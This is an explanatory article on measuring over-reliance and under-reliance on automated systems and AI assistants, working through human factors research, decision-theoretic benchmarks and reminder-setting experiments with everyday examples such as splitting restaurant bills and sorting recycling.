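# Over-reliance and under-reliance on automation: measuring how often people do everyday tasks themselves or hand them to a system

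## What it means to rely on a system or on oneself

Over-reliance on automation means using an automated system more than its reliability and the user's own ability justify. Under-reliance means using it less than they justify. Both terms come from human factors research, the study of people working with machines, which at first dealt mostly with pilots and industrial plant operators. Researchers now also use them for phone reminders, driver assistance and AI chat programs. A system is any automated tool that can do all or part of a task for a person. An assistant is one kind of system, either an AI chat program or an agent, which is an AI that carries out several steps on its user's behalf.

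A person can describe how much they depend on a system with a single figure, such as "I use the assistant 70% of the time". To judge whether 70% is too much, we first need to know what the figure counts, and then consider the task and the person.

Suppose Ruth often eats out with friends and works out who owes what. Over a few months she splits twenty bills, each time with an assistant available on her phone. She gives eight to the assistant and does twelve in her head. Each bill is an occasion, meaning one instance of a task that she could have done with the system or alone. Reliance is a behaviour, and she showed it on the eight bills where she used the system's answer instead of producing her own. She showed self-reliance on the other twelve because she did the work herself although the system was available. Her reliance share is 8 divided by 20, or 40%.

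Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define the same division formally. The person and the system each have an answer, and the final answer must equal one of them. They call it self-reliance if the final answer matches the person's and AI reliance if it matches the system's. When the two answers agree, the final answer matches both, so this definition can't separate the two kinds of reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore look only at disagreements. They define the reliance level as the probability that someone goes with the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from their own. Suppose Ruth had worked out all twenty bills before looking at the assistant's version, the two had differed on five, and she had gone with the assistant on three.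 Her reliance level would be 60%. This figure isn't interchangeable with the 40%, because it measures how often she chooses the assistant's answer when it differs from hers, while the 40% measures how often she uses the phone.

### What counts as handing a bill over

The 40% rests on decisions that whoever does the counting has to make, and few of them are obvious.

Suppose Ruth also split five bills on evenings when her phone was flat. Including them would make her rate of using the assistant 8 out of 25, or 32%. They don't count as occasions under the definition above, because she had no choice to make, though anyone who just asks her how often she uses the assistant will probably include them. It is harder to classify a bill she split when the phone worked but she didn't think of the assistant. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' Automation Usage Decisions and the Sources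 of Misuse and Disuse*, call this a recognition error, meaning that the person does not notice that both the automated and the manual way are available. Such a bill belongs among the twenty, since she could have used the assistant, but it would be odd to say that she decided against it.

Ruth corrected the assistant's split on two of the eight bills before sending it round, because it had charged the wine to someone who was not drinking. If those two don't count as reliance, the share is 30%; if each counts as half, it is 35%. Corrections to text are harder to count than corrections to sums. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people accept some parts of an output and reject others, and that it is unclear what to record for someone who accepts an assistant's argument for one option and then picks the other.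 It proposes, among other measures, edit distance, which is the amount of change between one text and another. This gives a fraction for each occasion instead of a yes or no, but it counts a changed comma and a changed figure about the same.

How much a person does when handing a task to a system varies. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), which draws on the company's usage records for its assistant Claude, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median session that produced a blog post contained one human prompt. A count of blog posts would include each as one occasion of reliance.

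Checking raises the same problem. Ruth redid the sum on three more of the eight bills and got the same answer, which leaves three, or 15%, that she passed on unchecked and unchanged. The gap between using a system and using it unchecked can be wide in a real workplace. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. On average they said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. Their main explanation was that they work alongside Claude and check its output. Some may also have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all, and others a light look over the result.

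Some tasks are done only because an assistant is available. Four of Ruth's eight bills were itemised splits, with each friend paying for exactly what they ate. On her own, she would have divided the total evenly. Removing those four from both the numerator and the denominator lowers the share to 4 out of 16, or 25%. The engineers estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. If both averages hold, about 16 percentage points of the 59% are extra work, and Claude's share of the work that would have been done anyway is closer to 51%. This estimate is rough because the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, offered answers in bands twenty points wide.

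"Would not have" is also a looser test than "could not have". In *Atria Dawn* (2026), 56 people who worked with AI answered the stricter question of whether they could have completed their own part of a task without it, with scope, quality and other resources held fixed. They answered no for 151 of 455 tasks (33.2%), all of them reported by 27 of the participants. Those tasks are not occasions, because self-reliance was not an option. Ruth's four itemised bills still count as occasions because she could have done them by hand, even though she would not have bothered.

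Ruth's share also depends on whether any contact with the assistant counts as reliance. On three of the twelve bills she did "alone", she asked it what tip is customary. Counting those three raises her share to 55%.

| Counting rule | Sum | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Every bill with the assistant to hand | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Also the five bills with a flat phone | 8 of 25 | 32% |
| Each corrected split counts as half | 7 of 20 | 35% |
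| Corrected splits do not count | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Only splits passed on unchecked and unchanged | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Without the four splits she would not have itemised | 4 of 16 | 25% |
| Any question to the assistant counts | 11 of 20 | 55% |

### Delegation, advice and offloading

Researchers distinguish delegation, such as handing over the bill, from taking advice, such as asking about the tip. In delegation, a person hands over a whole task, as when Ruth photographs the receipt and tells the assistant to work out the shares and send everyone a payment request. When she takes advice, she still makes the decision. If she works out £27 each and the assistant's answer is £29, she has to choose between them.

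Cognitive offloading is using an external aid to reduce the mental work of a task, as when Ruth sets a phone reminder to pay a friend back on Friday. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* gives diary entries and to-do lists as everyday cases, and notes that each reminder takes little effort, but the effort adds up when people set reminders for everything they would have remembered anyway. A reminder contains no advice for Ruth to accept or reject, so the usual way to over-rely on reminders is to set too many. The categories overlap, because giving the assistant a long sum also reduces mental work and so counts as offloading.

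People can delegate some parts of a task and keep others, so anyone who reports a single percentage for such work has to decide which part it describes. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults about 45 things an AI agent might do for them. They argue that handing over a task differs from taking advice because the agent may also plan and act, and they divide delegation into execution, collaboration, leadership and authority. In their written answers, respondents often wanted the AI to carry out much of a task while a person kept the final say. In the 151 tasks in *Atria Dawn*, people could not have done their share without AI, yet humans chose the final goal in 144 of them.

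### Misuse, disuse and trust

The terms for relying too much or too little on automation go back to *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), a review of how operators deal with automated equipment. Use means that an operator voluntarily turns automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. If fires are rare enough, even a good smoke detector will go off mostly for things like burnt toast, and the household may take the battery out. Abuse is a decision by designers or managers, not operators, to automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it, and it can lead to both misuse and disuse.

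Over-reliance was first used to explain misuse, and under-reliance is a later name for disuse. Parasuraman and Riley's short definitions don't specify what "over" is measured against. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, supplied a standard. A rational person relies on an automated aid when doing so brings the larger gain or the smaller loss. Ignoring the aid in that case is disuse, and following it when ignoring it would bring a better result is misuse. A benchmark is the pattern of use that a stated standard, such as accuracy or payoff, would recommend to a particular person on a particular task. Working one out takes some arithmetic with losses and error rates.

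Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define misuse differently, as what happens when people unknowingly violate the assumptions that automation depends on and rely on it inappropriately. In one of their cases, the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. The crew followed the system when it was wrong, and it is a stretch to call that using it too often.

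Lee and See's main contribution is to separate trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose if the system fails, while reliance is behaviour. Whether trust leads to reliance depends on the person's intention and then on the circumstances in which they act on it. Someone may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Ruth trusts the assistant's arithmetic completely but still halves a bill for two in her head, because typing is slower. A person may also rely on a system they have little trust in because they have no better option.

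Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short. Trust can also have poor resolution, so that it hardly differs between a mediocre system and an excellent one, or lack specificity, as when Ruth trusts the assistant with crumpled receipts because it is good at sums. Reliance is miscalibrated when a person uses a system more or less than its reliability and their own ability warrant. A reliance share might reveal this, but a trust questionnaire does not measure it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

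### Two meanings of over-reliance

Current definitions usually describe over-reliance as adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to the system when one should not. Ibrahim and colleagues define it this way, and *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, gives nearly the same definition. These are different faults, and a person can commit either without the other.

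Most of Ruth's bills are for two or three people, and she does those sums faster than she can type them. Suppose her benchmark, which accounts for her time and accuracy, is to use the assistant on four bills in twenty. She uses it on eight, and all eight answers are right. Her friend Tom is bad at arithmetic, and his benchmark is fifteen in twenty, but he uses the assistant on only six. On one of them it misreads a 3 as an 8, and he passes the total on without checking it. A researcher who compares frequency of use with the benchmark will call Ruth over-reliant and Tom under-reliant, while one who counts accepted errors will call only Tom over-reliant.

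Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments in which participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs shown for about three-quarters of a second, with an automated detector's verdict to help them. Participants erred 27% of the time when the detector was wrong and 13% when it was right, and the researchers concluded that misuse was more common than disuse. In companion experiments, participants saw the detector's verdict only after giving their own answer. At the end, they chose whether their own decisions or the detector's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Of those who had learned that the detector did far better than they had, 81% chose their own decisions, which is plainly disuse. The researchers attributed the reversal to timing, since seeing the verdict first tempts people to skip their own search. That may well be right, but the measure also changed, from accepted errors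 to a choice between two performers, so the results cannot show how much of the reversal each change caused. The 27% also includes errors participants would have made without the detector, which is one reason newer experiments record a first answer and then check whether people switch to good advice or reject bad advice.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish two standards. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepted advice that turned out to be correct or rejected advice that turned out to be wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person deferred whenever they could expect the system to do better than they would. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Over 100,000 decisions, someone who always follows this AI would make about one mistake, compared with about 40,000 alone,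 yet the outcome-graded standard would count that one mistake as over-reliance. Fok and Weld also object that outcome-graded reliance depends on chance. If two identical loan applicants get the same prediction and only one defaults, accepting the prediction was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the cases apart.

They prefer the strategy-graded standard, and they are surely right to use it for judging a habit. It requires more information, since somebody has to estimate how well the person and the system would each do on the task, whereas counting accepted errors needs only an answer key. It doesn't excuse blind acceptance, because the estimate can take into account the details of the case and the recommendation itself. For example, a bill that charges £800 for a pizza ought to lower anyone's confidence in the assistant that produced it.

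Guo and colleagues found that the two meanings conflict in published experiments. A person with an AI often does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people rely on the AI too little. But when researchers sort the same decisions case by case, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting bad recommendations, which suggests that people rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues resolve the contradiction by separating two losses, one from following the AI too often or too rarely and the other from following it in the wrong cases. Ruth could cut back to four bills in twenty, the share her benchmark calls for, and still hand over the wrong ones if she chose four tables for two and worked out the bill for a party of eleven in her head.

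## When handing a task over is the better choice

A reliance share can be judged too high or too low only against a benchmark. Ruth's benchmark was four bills in twenty and Tom's was fifteen. The simplest way to set such a benchmark is to find the share that produces the most right answers.

### The most accurate share

Suppose Tom is sorting his household packaging and has to decide, item by item, whether it can go in the recycling. The council's rules settle each case, so his answer is either right or wrong. On his own he is right 60% of the time. An assistant that looks at a photo of the item is right 80% of the time. Tom has no idea which items he or the assistant will get wrong, so the ones he hands over are no easier or harder than the ones he keeps. If r is his reliance share, then

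accuracy = 0.8r + 0.6(1 − r)

which simplifies to 0.6 + 0.2r. Tom gets 60% right if he hands over nothing and 80% if he hands over everything. In between, every ten extra items in a hundred bring him two more right answers on average. Judged by accuracy alone, his benchmark is 100% and any lower share is under-reliance, although a share of 90% costs him only two items in a hundred.

Tom gets 60% of the items right on his own and the assistant gets 80% right. He can't tell which items the assistant will get wrong, so he does best by using it on all hundred. If he uses it on only 80% of them because it is right 80% of the time, his expected accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.76, or 76%. He gets about twelve of the other twenty items right, and the assistant would have got about sixteen.

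Probability matching is the habit of choosing each option about as often as it turns out to be correct. In a typical demonstration, people guess which of two lamps will light up next. If the green lamp lights 80% of the time, in random order, someone who always guesses green is right 80% of the time, while someone who guesses green on 80% of the rounds is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

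Because Tom's formula is a straight line, his best choice is always to hand over everything or nothing. If he were right 85% of the time, he should hand over nothing. Handing over 70% could be his benchmark only if he and the assistant were equally good, and then every other share would do equally well. So if 70% is the right share for somebody, that person must either be able to tell some cases from others or care about something besides accuracy.

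### Telling the cases apart

Suppose next that Tom's mistakes are independent of the assistant's, so he is right on 60% of items whether or not the assistant is. Out of a hundred items, both are right on 48, only the assistant is right on 32, only Tom is right on 12, and both are wrong on 8.

If Tom somehow knew which eighty items the assistant would get right and handed over exactly those, all eighty answers would be right. He would get 60% of the other twenty right, which adds twelve. The total of 92% is the best that any division of the items could achieve, because neither Tom nor the assistant can answer the last eight.

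He could also choose badly. Suppose he hands over eighty items, including all twenty that the assistant gets wrong, so it gets sixty right. He answers the other twenty himself and gets twelve right, though the assistant would have answered them all correctly. The total is 72%, which is worse than choosing at random and eight points worse than handing over everything.

| What Tom hands over | Reliance share | Right answers in 100 |
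|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60 |
| Everything | 100% | 80 |
| Eighty items at random | 80% | 76 |
| Eighty items, including all the assistant gets wrong | 80% | 72 |
| Exactly the eighty the assistant gets right | 80% | 92 |
| Only the 32 that it gets right and he gets wrong | 32% | 92 |

If Tom reported using the assistant 80% of the time, we couldn't tell from that figure whether he was doing much better than the assistant alone or somewhat worse. To reach the best possible accuracy of 92%, he has to hand over the 32 items that only the assistant gets right and keep the 12 that only he gets right. What he does with the other 56 doesn't affect accuracy, so someone with perfect judgement could report using the assistant anywhere from 32% to 88% of the time.

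The best possible accuracy also depends on the independence assumption. If the assistant were right on every item that Tom could do, he could add nothing, and the best possible accuracy would be 80%. If Tom were right on all twenty items that the assistant got wrong, it would be 100%.

People sorting packaging don't know the right answers in advance, but they do notice things about the items. Suppose half of Tom's packaging is cans and bottles, which he sorts correctly 90% of the time. The other half is coffee cups, crisp tubes and other mixed materials, which he gets right only 30% of the time because he assumes that anything resembling cardboard is recyclable. He still averages 60%. The assistant is right 80% of the time on both kinds. If Tom sorts the cans and bottles himself and hands over the rest, he gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 85% right while handing over half the items.

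The rule is to hand over a case when the system is more likely than you are to get it right. The benchmark share is the proportion of cases where this is true, so it changes with the mix of cases. After a party, when 80% of Tom's packaging is cans and bottles, his benchmark falls to 20%. If the share he hands over dropped from 50% to 20% that week, he would be as well calibrated as before.

### Accepting and overriding recommendations

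Tom decides whether to hand over an item before he sees any answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, instead analyse people who see an AI's recommendation before accepting or overriding it. They define adherence as the proportion of recommendations that a person accepts. They assume each decision has two options, so overriding a wrong recommendation produces a right answer and overriding a right one produces a mistake.

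In their main example, the AI is right on seven of ten decisions and the person accepts seven of its recommendations. If those are the seven right ones, final accuracy is 100%. Each wrong recommendation the person accepts means they override a right one, so accuracy falls to 80%, 60% or 40% if they accept one, two or three wrong ones. Someone who can't tell good recommendations from bad ones should expect 58% accuracy (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but would get 70% by accepting everything.

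They also show that the same accuracy can come from opposite behaviour. With the same AI, one person can reach 60% by accepting only 30% of its recommendations, all of them correct, while another can reach 60% by accepting 90%, if the 10% they override are all correct. If a new kind of explanation raised accuracy to 60%, a researcher who recorded only accuracy couldn't tell whether it had improved people's judgement or made them accept more recommendations.

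Under-reliance can make it impossible for a person to do better than the AI alone. To beat the AI, a person has to override more wrong recommendations than right ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, only ten recommendations in a hundred are wrong, so someone who overrides more than twenty is certain to do worse than the AI alone, however good their judgement. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the limit is sixty. People who accept too many recommendations still have some chance of beating the AI, provided they override at least one.

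Schoeffer and colleagues describe people as over-reliant when they accept a larger share of an AI's recommendations than the share that are right, and as under-reliant when they accept a smaller one. This amounts to advising people to match their acceptance rate to the AI's accuracy, which is sound only for someone who can tell good recommendations from bad. In an experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan that they reanalyse, the AI was right about 67% of the time. Participants in one condition accepted 86% of its recommendations and got 61.5% of their answers right. They were over-reliant by the definition, but their overrides were no better than guesses: in every 100 decisions, they replaced 10 right recommendations and only 4 wrong ones. If they had accepted only 67% of recommendations without learning to choose better, their accuracy would have dropped to about 56%, whereas accepting everything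 would have raised it to 67%. Advising these people to rely less on the AI would have been a mistake unless somebody also taught them to spot its errors.

To measure how well people choose, Schoeffer and colleagues calculate Q, which is 0 for the worst accuracy possible given how many recommendations people accept and 1 for the best. Q was 0.29 in that condition and 0.53 in one condition of another experiment, where people accepted about 60% of the recommendations of an AI that was right 57% of the time. The gap exaggerates the difference in judgement because guessing also gives a different Q in each experiment. When people accept more recommendations than the AI gets right, guessing gives a Q of 1 minus the AI's accuracy, which is about 0.33 in the first experiment and 0.43 in the second. So the first group did slightly worse than guessing and the second moderately better.

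A person can also outperform an AI by luck. If the AI is right on seven of ten decisions and the person accepts seven at random, the person beats the AI 18% of the time. If the AI is right on 60 of 100 decisions and the person accepts 95 at random, the chance is 31%, because only three of the five overrides need to be correct. Someone who barely uses their own judgement can therefore appear to improve the system's results.

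### The wrong rate and the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues measure two losses in payoff, one from accepting the AI's answer at the wrong rate and one from accepting it in the wrong cases. They assume that the person has formed an answer, has seen the AI's, and chooses between them.

Suppose Tom now writes down his own answer to each of the hundred items before looking at the assistant's, and scores a point for each final answer he gets right. Their answers differ on 44 items, and the assistant is right on 32 of these and Tom on the other 12. If he always went with the assistant, the better performer overall, he would score 80, which Guo and colleagues call the rational baseline. If he picked the right answer every time the two differed, he would score 92, the rational benchmark. Combining his answers with the assistant's can therefore add at most 12 points to the baseline.

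Under the benchmark, someone choosing perfectly would side with the assistant in 32 of the 44 disagreements, or 73%. Suppose Tom sides with it in 33, or 75%, but picks them at random. He can expect to be right in 24 of those 33 and in 3 of the 11 where he keeps his own answer. Adding the 48 answers on which they agreed and were right brings his expected score to 75.

To see why Tom fell short, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score possible at his rate of siding with the assistant. A perfect chooser who had to side with the assistant 33 times would make one mistake and score 91. Tom's reliance loss is therefore 1 point (92 − 91), and his discrimination loss, from failing to tell good advice from bad, is 16 points (91 − 75). The framework divides these losses by the 12 points on offer, giving 0.08 and 1.33, which add up to more than 1 because he scored below the baseline. If he had sided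 with the assistant every time, he would have had no discrimination loss and scored 80, which is 5 points more than he did, even though his rate would have been much further from the best one.

Whether Tom relied on the assistant too much or too little also depends on how much he could have known. The 73% benchmark assumes he has enough information to settle every disagreement. If he has only the overall figures of 60% and 80%, he does best by siding with the assistant every time, so his benchmark is 100%. The same 33 choices then count as under-reliance instead of slight over-reliance. There would also be no 12-point gain to divide by, since combining the answers could not help him.

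In most experiments each case is unique, so researchers can't estimate how often the AI is right on a case they have seen only once. Guo and colleagues give two approximations. The first assumes a perfect reader could work out the correct answer from the case, which sets the highest possible benchmark. The second groups similar cases and sets a lower one. They report results from the first and say that the second supports the same conclusions. However, some of what they count as discrimination loss under the first may be mistakes that nobody could have avoided.

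Guo and colleagues apply the framework to three published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark hardly exceeded the baseline. People had almost nothing to gain by using their own judgement, so the experiment was a poor test of whether they could improve on the AI. In another, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with an AI about as accurate as they were. They sided with the AI more often than was optimal under the benchmark, which would count as over-reliance if a study measured only how often they did so, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of their loss came from accepting the AI's answers on questions where they should have relied on themselves. Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations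 that help people find those questions rather than adjust their general trust.

One acknowledged limit of the framework is that the final answer must be either the person's or the assistant's. That suits recycling, but if Tom guesses that a sofa will cost £40 to remove and the assistant estimates £80, he may well settle on £60.

### Costs other than mistakes

Most everyday choices about using a system involve more than getting the right answer. Handing a task over saves effort, but asking and checking take time, and some tasks are pleasant or worth practising. We can put these into one inequality. Hand the task over when

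E(self) × L + T(self) > E(system) × L + T(ask) + T(check) + J + P

E is the chance of a mistake in the finished result, and L is the stakes, measured as the loss a mistake would cause. T(self) is the time and effort of doing the task. T(ask) and T(check) are the time and effort of explaining it to the system and checking the result. J is the enjoyment the person gives up, which is negative for a chore, and P is the value of the lost practice. All of these except E have to be in the same unit, such as the minutes the person would give up.

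Suppose Ruth is learning Spanish and has to write to the owner of a holiday flat about arrival times. Writing the message herself takes 25 minutes, with a 20% chance of a mistake that takes an hour to sort out, so the expected time is 25 + 0.2 × 60 = 37 minutes. Using the assistant takes 2 minutes of instructions and 3 of checking, with a 5% chance of the same mistake, so the expected time is 5 + 0.05 × 60 = 8 minutes. If only time mattered, she should hand the task over.

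But she likes writing in Spanish, and she values the pleasure at 10 minutes and the practice at 15. Counting the loss of both, handing the letter over takes the equivalent of 33 minutes, which is still slightly better than writing it herself. With an exam next month, she might value the practice at 20 minutes, which raises the total to 38, and she should write the letter herself, even though neither her Spanish nor the assistant has changed. A researcher who didn't know about the exam would get her benchmark wrong, even knowing exactly how accurate she and the assistant were and how long each took.

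Higher stakes favour whichever option leaves fewer mistakes. If a wrong date would lose Ruth the flat, and she counts that loss as 600 minutes, writing the letter herself comes to 145 minutes in total and handing it over comes to 65, even with the exam coming up. If she were more reliable than the assistant at a task, higher stakes would favour doing it herself.

The inequality also gives a rule for checking. Suppose a check takes 3 minutes, and skipping it would raise the chance of a mistake in the assistant's letter from 5% to 15%. If a mistake would lose her an hour, checking saves 6 minutes on average, so she should check. For a thank-you note, where a mistake might lose her 10 minutes, checking saves only 1 minute on average, which is less than the 3 minutes it takes. Passing the note on unread would then be reasonable, although many researchers would call it over-reliance if the note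 contained an error.

Lost practice is the hardest term to estimate, because the loss may not add up evenly. Handing over one letter barely affects Ruth's Spanish, but handing over every letter for two years might weaken it a lot. If she decides letter by letter and counts the loss as zero each time, she'll hand over all of them and may regret it. Experiments with chat assistants have only begun to measure how much skill people lose this way.

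### Accuracy, payoff and reflection

The benchmarks so far use two standards for the better choice. One is accuracy, meaning which option produces the most right answers, and the other is payoff, meaning which option leaves the person best off once the stakes and costs are included. AI companies' own guidelines include a third standard, whether the person would approve of their reliance if they thought it over.

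Accuracy is the easiest standard to apply, since a researcher needs only an answer key and a record of who was right. But it ignores the person's time and weights every mistake equally, so a yoghurt pot in the wrong bin counts as much as a wrong dose of medicine. Schoeffer and colleagues partly allow for this by extending their analysis to F-scores, which can penalise accepting a wrong recommendation more heavily than overriding a right one. F-scores still leave out effort and enjoyment. If a system is better than a person at every case of some task, judging by accuracy alone means handing over all of it, even a sudoku the person would enjoy solving.

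Payoff avoids these problems, but somebody has to set the values. In the laboratory, the researcher does. Guo and colleagues illustrate their method with an imaginary experiment that pays 50 cents per correct answer, and experiments on reminders award points, which lets researchers calculate a benchmark for each participant. Even there, the choice of scoring rule affects the result. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton in which participants judged, with an AI's help, whether a defendant would be arrested again. These participants did better than people without the AI when scored on the probability they gave, but only about as well when scored on a yes-or-no answer.

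Outside the laboratory, the researcher must either guess the person's values or ask for them. A guess could easily miss something like Ruth's exam. If the researcher asks, the person can make almost any share correct by naming a large enough J. For example, someone who spends an evening adding up receipts badly can claim to have enjoyed it. Payoff can therefore show that a person is miscalibrated only if the values are fixed before anyone looks at the behaviour.

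Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its assistant to behave and is used in training. It says Claude should avoid fostering excessive reliance on itself when that isn't in the person's genuine interest, and it treats reliance as acceptable if the person would still approve of it after thinking it over. A person who needs a working script, for example, may have no wish to learn programming. Reliance is less acceptable if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for them. By this standard, Ruth could hand over every letter if she only wanted the flat, but not if she had told the assistant that she was trying to learn Spanish. Anthropic also warns against paternalism and moralising, which it considers disrespectful.

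OpenAI's nearest counterpart is in its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) reports that the version of 29 October 2026 lists human agency among five core values and asks models to help users make their own decisions. The relevant passage is about what users want in general, not specifically how much they should rely on a model. According to the extracts quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model can help a user consider whether they might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email, but it mustn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

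OpenAI's caution points to the main objection to reflection as a standard, which is that nobody can observe what a person would endorse. The assistant has to guess, and the company that trains it to guess also earns money when people use it. A person may also endorse different things at different times. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026) describes a Model Spec example in which a user asks the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate fondant. The model should check, and place the order if the user confirms the exception. thezvi accepts that this is a valid option but thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly. Similarly, if Ruth told the assistant in January to make her draft her own letters and then asked it for a finished one in March, she might endorse either the instruction or the request, depending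 on when somebody asked her.

People can also endorse a habit because they are mistaken about the facts. Many of Dzindolet and colleagues' participants who chose their own decisions over the better detector's would probably have defended that choice if asked to think it over. Ruth can decide how much her practice is worth to her by thinking about it, but she can't learn that way how often she or the assistant makes mistakes. A researcher would have to measure both error rates and show them to her before asking whether she was happy with her share.

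## Experiments that let people choose between memory and reminders

Memory researchers use a task in which they measure how often each person makes mistakes with and without a reminder, and set the value of a right answer before the person chooses whether to use one. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) cites diary studies in which 50–70% of everyday memory failures were failures to do something the person had meant to do.

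In 2015 Sam Gilbert, a psychologist at University College London, let people choose whether to set reminders in a computer task. They set more when they had three things to remember than when they had one, and more when pop-up sums interrupted them. These choices were sensible, but Gilbert couldn't tell whether anyone set too many reminders, because the task gave no way to weigh a reminder's benefit against its drawbacks. *Optimal Use of Reminders* (Gilbert, Bird and colleagues, 2020) solved this by attaching a penalty to using reminders.

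### The optimal reminders task

Engeler and Gilbert (2020) describe the procedure in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*. Six yellow circles numbered 1 to 6 appear in a box on the screen. The participant drags them to the bottom edge in order, and a new circle replaces each one that leaves, starting with 7 in place of 1. A trial ends after 25 circles.

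Ten of the 25 circles are special and appear in blue, orange or pink before fading to yellow after two seconds. A special circle's initial colour matches one of the other edges of the box, and the participant has to drag it to that edge when its number comes up. If the 7 appears in blue, the participant must drag circles 2 to 6 to the bottom and then remember to drag the 7 to the left. By then other special circles have usually appeared too, so the participant has several instructions to remember.

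The participant can set a reminder by dragging the 7 next to the left edge as soon as it appears and leaving it there. When its turn comes, its position reminds the participant where it should go. This is like leaving a parcel by the front door as a reminder to post it.

Participants have to use memory alone on some trials and set reminders on others. These forced trials measure each person's accuracy with each method. People typically get 50–65% of the special circles right from memory and about 96% with reminders.

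In nine further trials, participants first choose between using memory, which earns 10 points for each special circle they get right, and using reminders, which earns fewer. The reminder offer takes each whole-number value from 1 to 9 points once, in random order.

A person's expected score per circle is 10 times their memory accuracy if they use memory, and the offer times their reminder accuracy if they use reminders. The two are equal when the offer is

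optimal indifference point = 10 × memory accuracy ÷ reminder accuracy

A person earns the most points by taking reminders above this offer and using memory below it. The actual indifference point is the offer at which the person is equally likely to choose either, which researchers estimate by fitting an S-shaped curve to the nine decisions. The reminder bias is the optimal point minus the actual one. It is positive if someone accepts reminders at offers where memory would have earned more, and negative if they turn down reminders that would have earned more.

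### The same share, two verdicts

Suppose Ruth and Tom both take the test and choose reminders whenever the offer is 4 points or more. Each uses reminders on six of the nine offers, a reliance share of 67%. With reminders, both get all the special circles right, but from memory Ruth gets 55% right and Tom gets 30%.

Ruth earns 5.5 points per circle from memory, so she should take reminders only at the four offers of 6, 7, 8 and 9 points, but she took six. Her actual indifference point is about 3.5, between 3 and 4, so she has a reminder bias of 5.5 − 3.5 = 2 points, which means she is over-relying on reminders.

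Tom's memory earns him 3 points per circle, so he is right to accept six offers. At an offer of 3, he earns the same either way. His bias is 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, which looks like slight under-reliance but arises only because offers come in whole points.

Ruth's mistake also loses her few points. With ten special circles per trial, her best strategy would earn 575 points over the nine choices, and the one she used earns 555. By using reminders 1.5 times as often as she should, she loses 3.5% of her possible score. If Tom copied Ruth's best strategy, he would lose 30 of his 480 points.

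In *Intention offloading*, Sachdeva and Gilbert (2024) gave 138 people the circles task and two visual tests, one of which involved judging which of two grids had more filled squares. People who were less confident in their visual judgements chose reminders more often, but they weren't more biased towards them. The researchers attributed this to ability, since the less confident people also tended to have weaker memories and so needed more reminders.

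A similar pattern appears with age. In an experiment that Gilbert and colleagues describe in their review, older adults remembered fewer circles than younger adults and chose reminders more often. Relative to their own accuracy, the older adults showed no significant bias towards reminders, while the younger adults used reminders when relying on memory would have earned them more. Counting reminders alone would have suggested that the older adults relied on them too much.

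One person's bias score is imprecise because the standard version of the task estimates their memory accuracy from only about 40 special circles. If Ruth's true accuracy is 55%, chance alone will often give her a measured accuracy as low as 47% or as high as 63%, which moves her optimal indifference point by 0.8 in either direction. This error matters little for an average over hundreds of people, but it could easily change the conclusion about someone whose true bias is small.

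### How biased people are

In all three experiments in *Optimal Use of Reminders*, participants were biased towards using reminders, even when they had a financial incentive to choose well. Gilbert and colleagues also found that differences between people were stable over time, so someone who over-used reminders in one session tended to do so in a later one.

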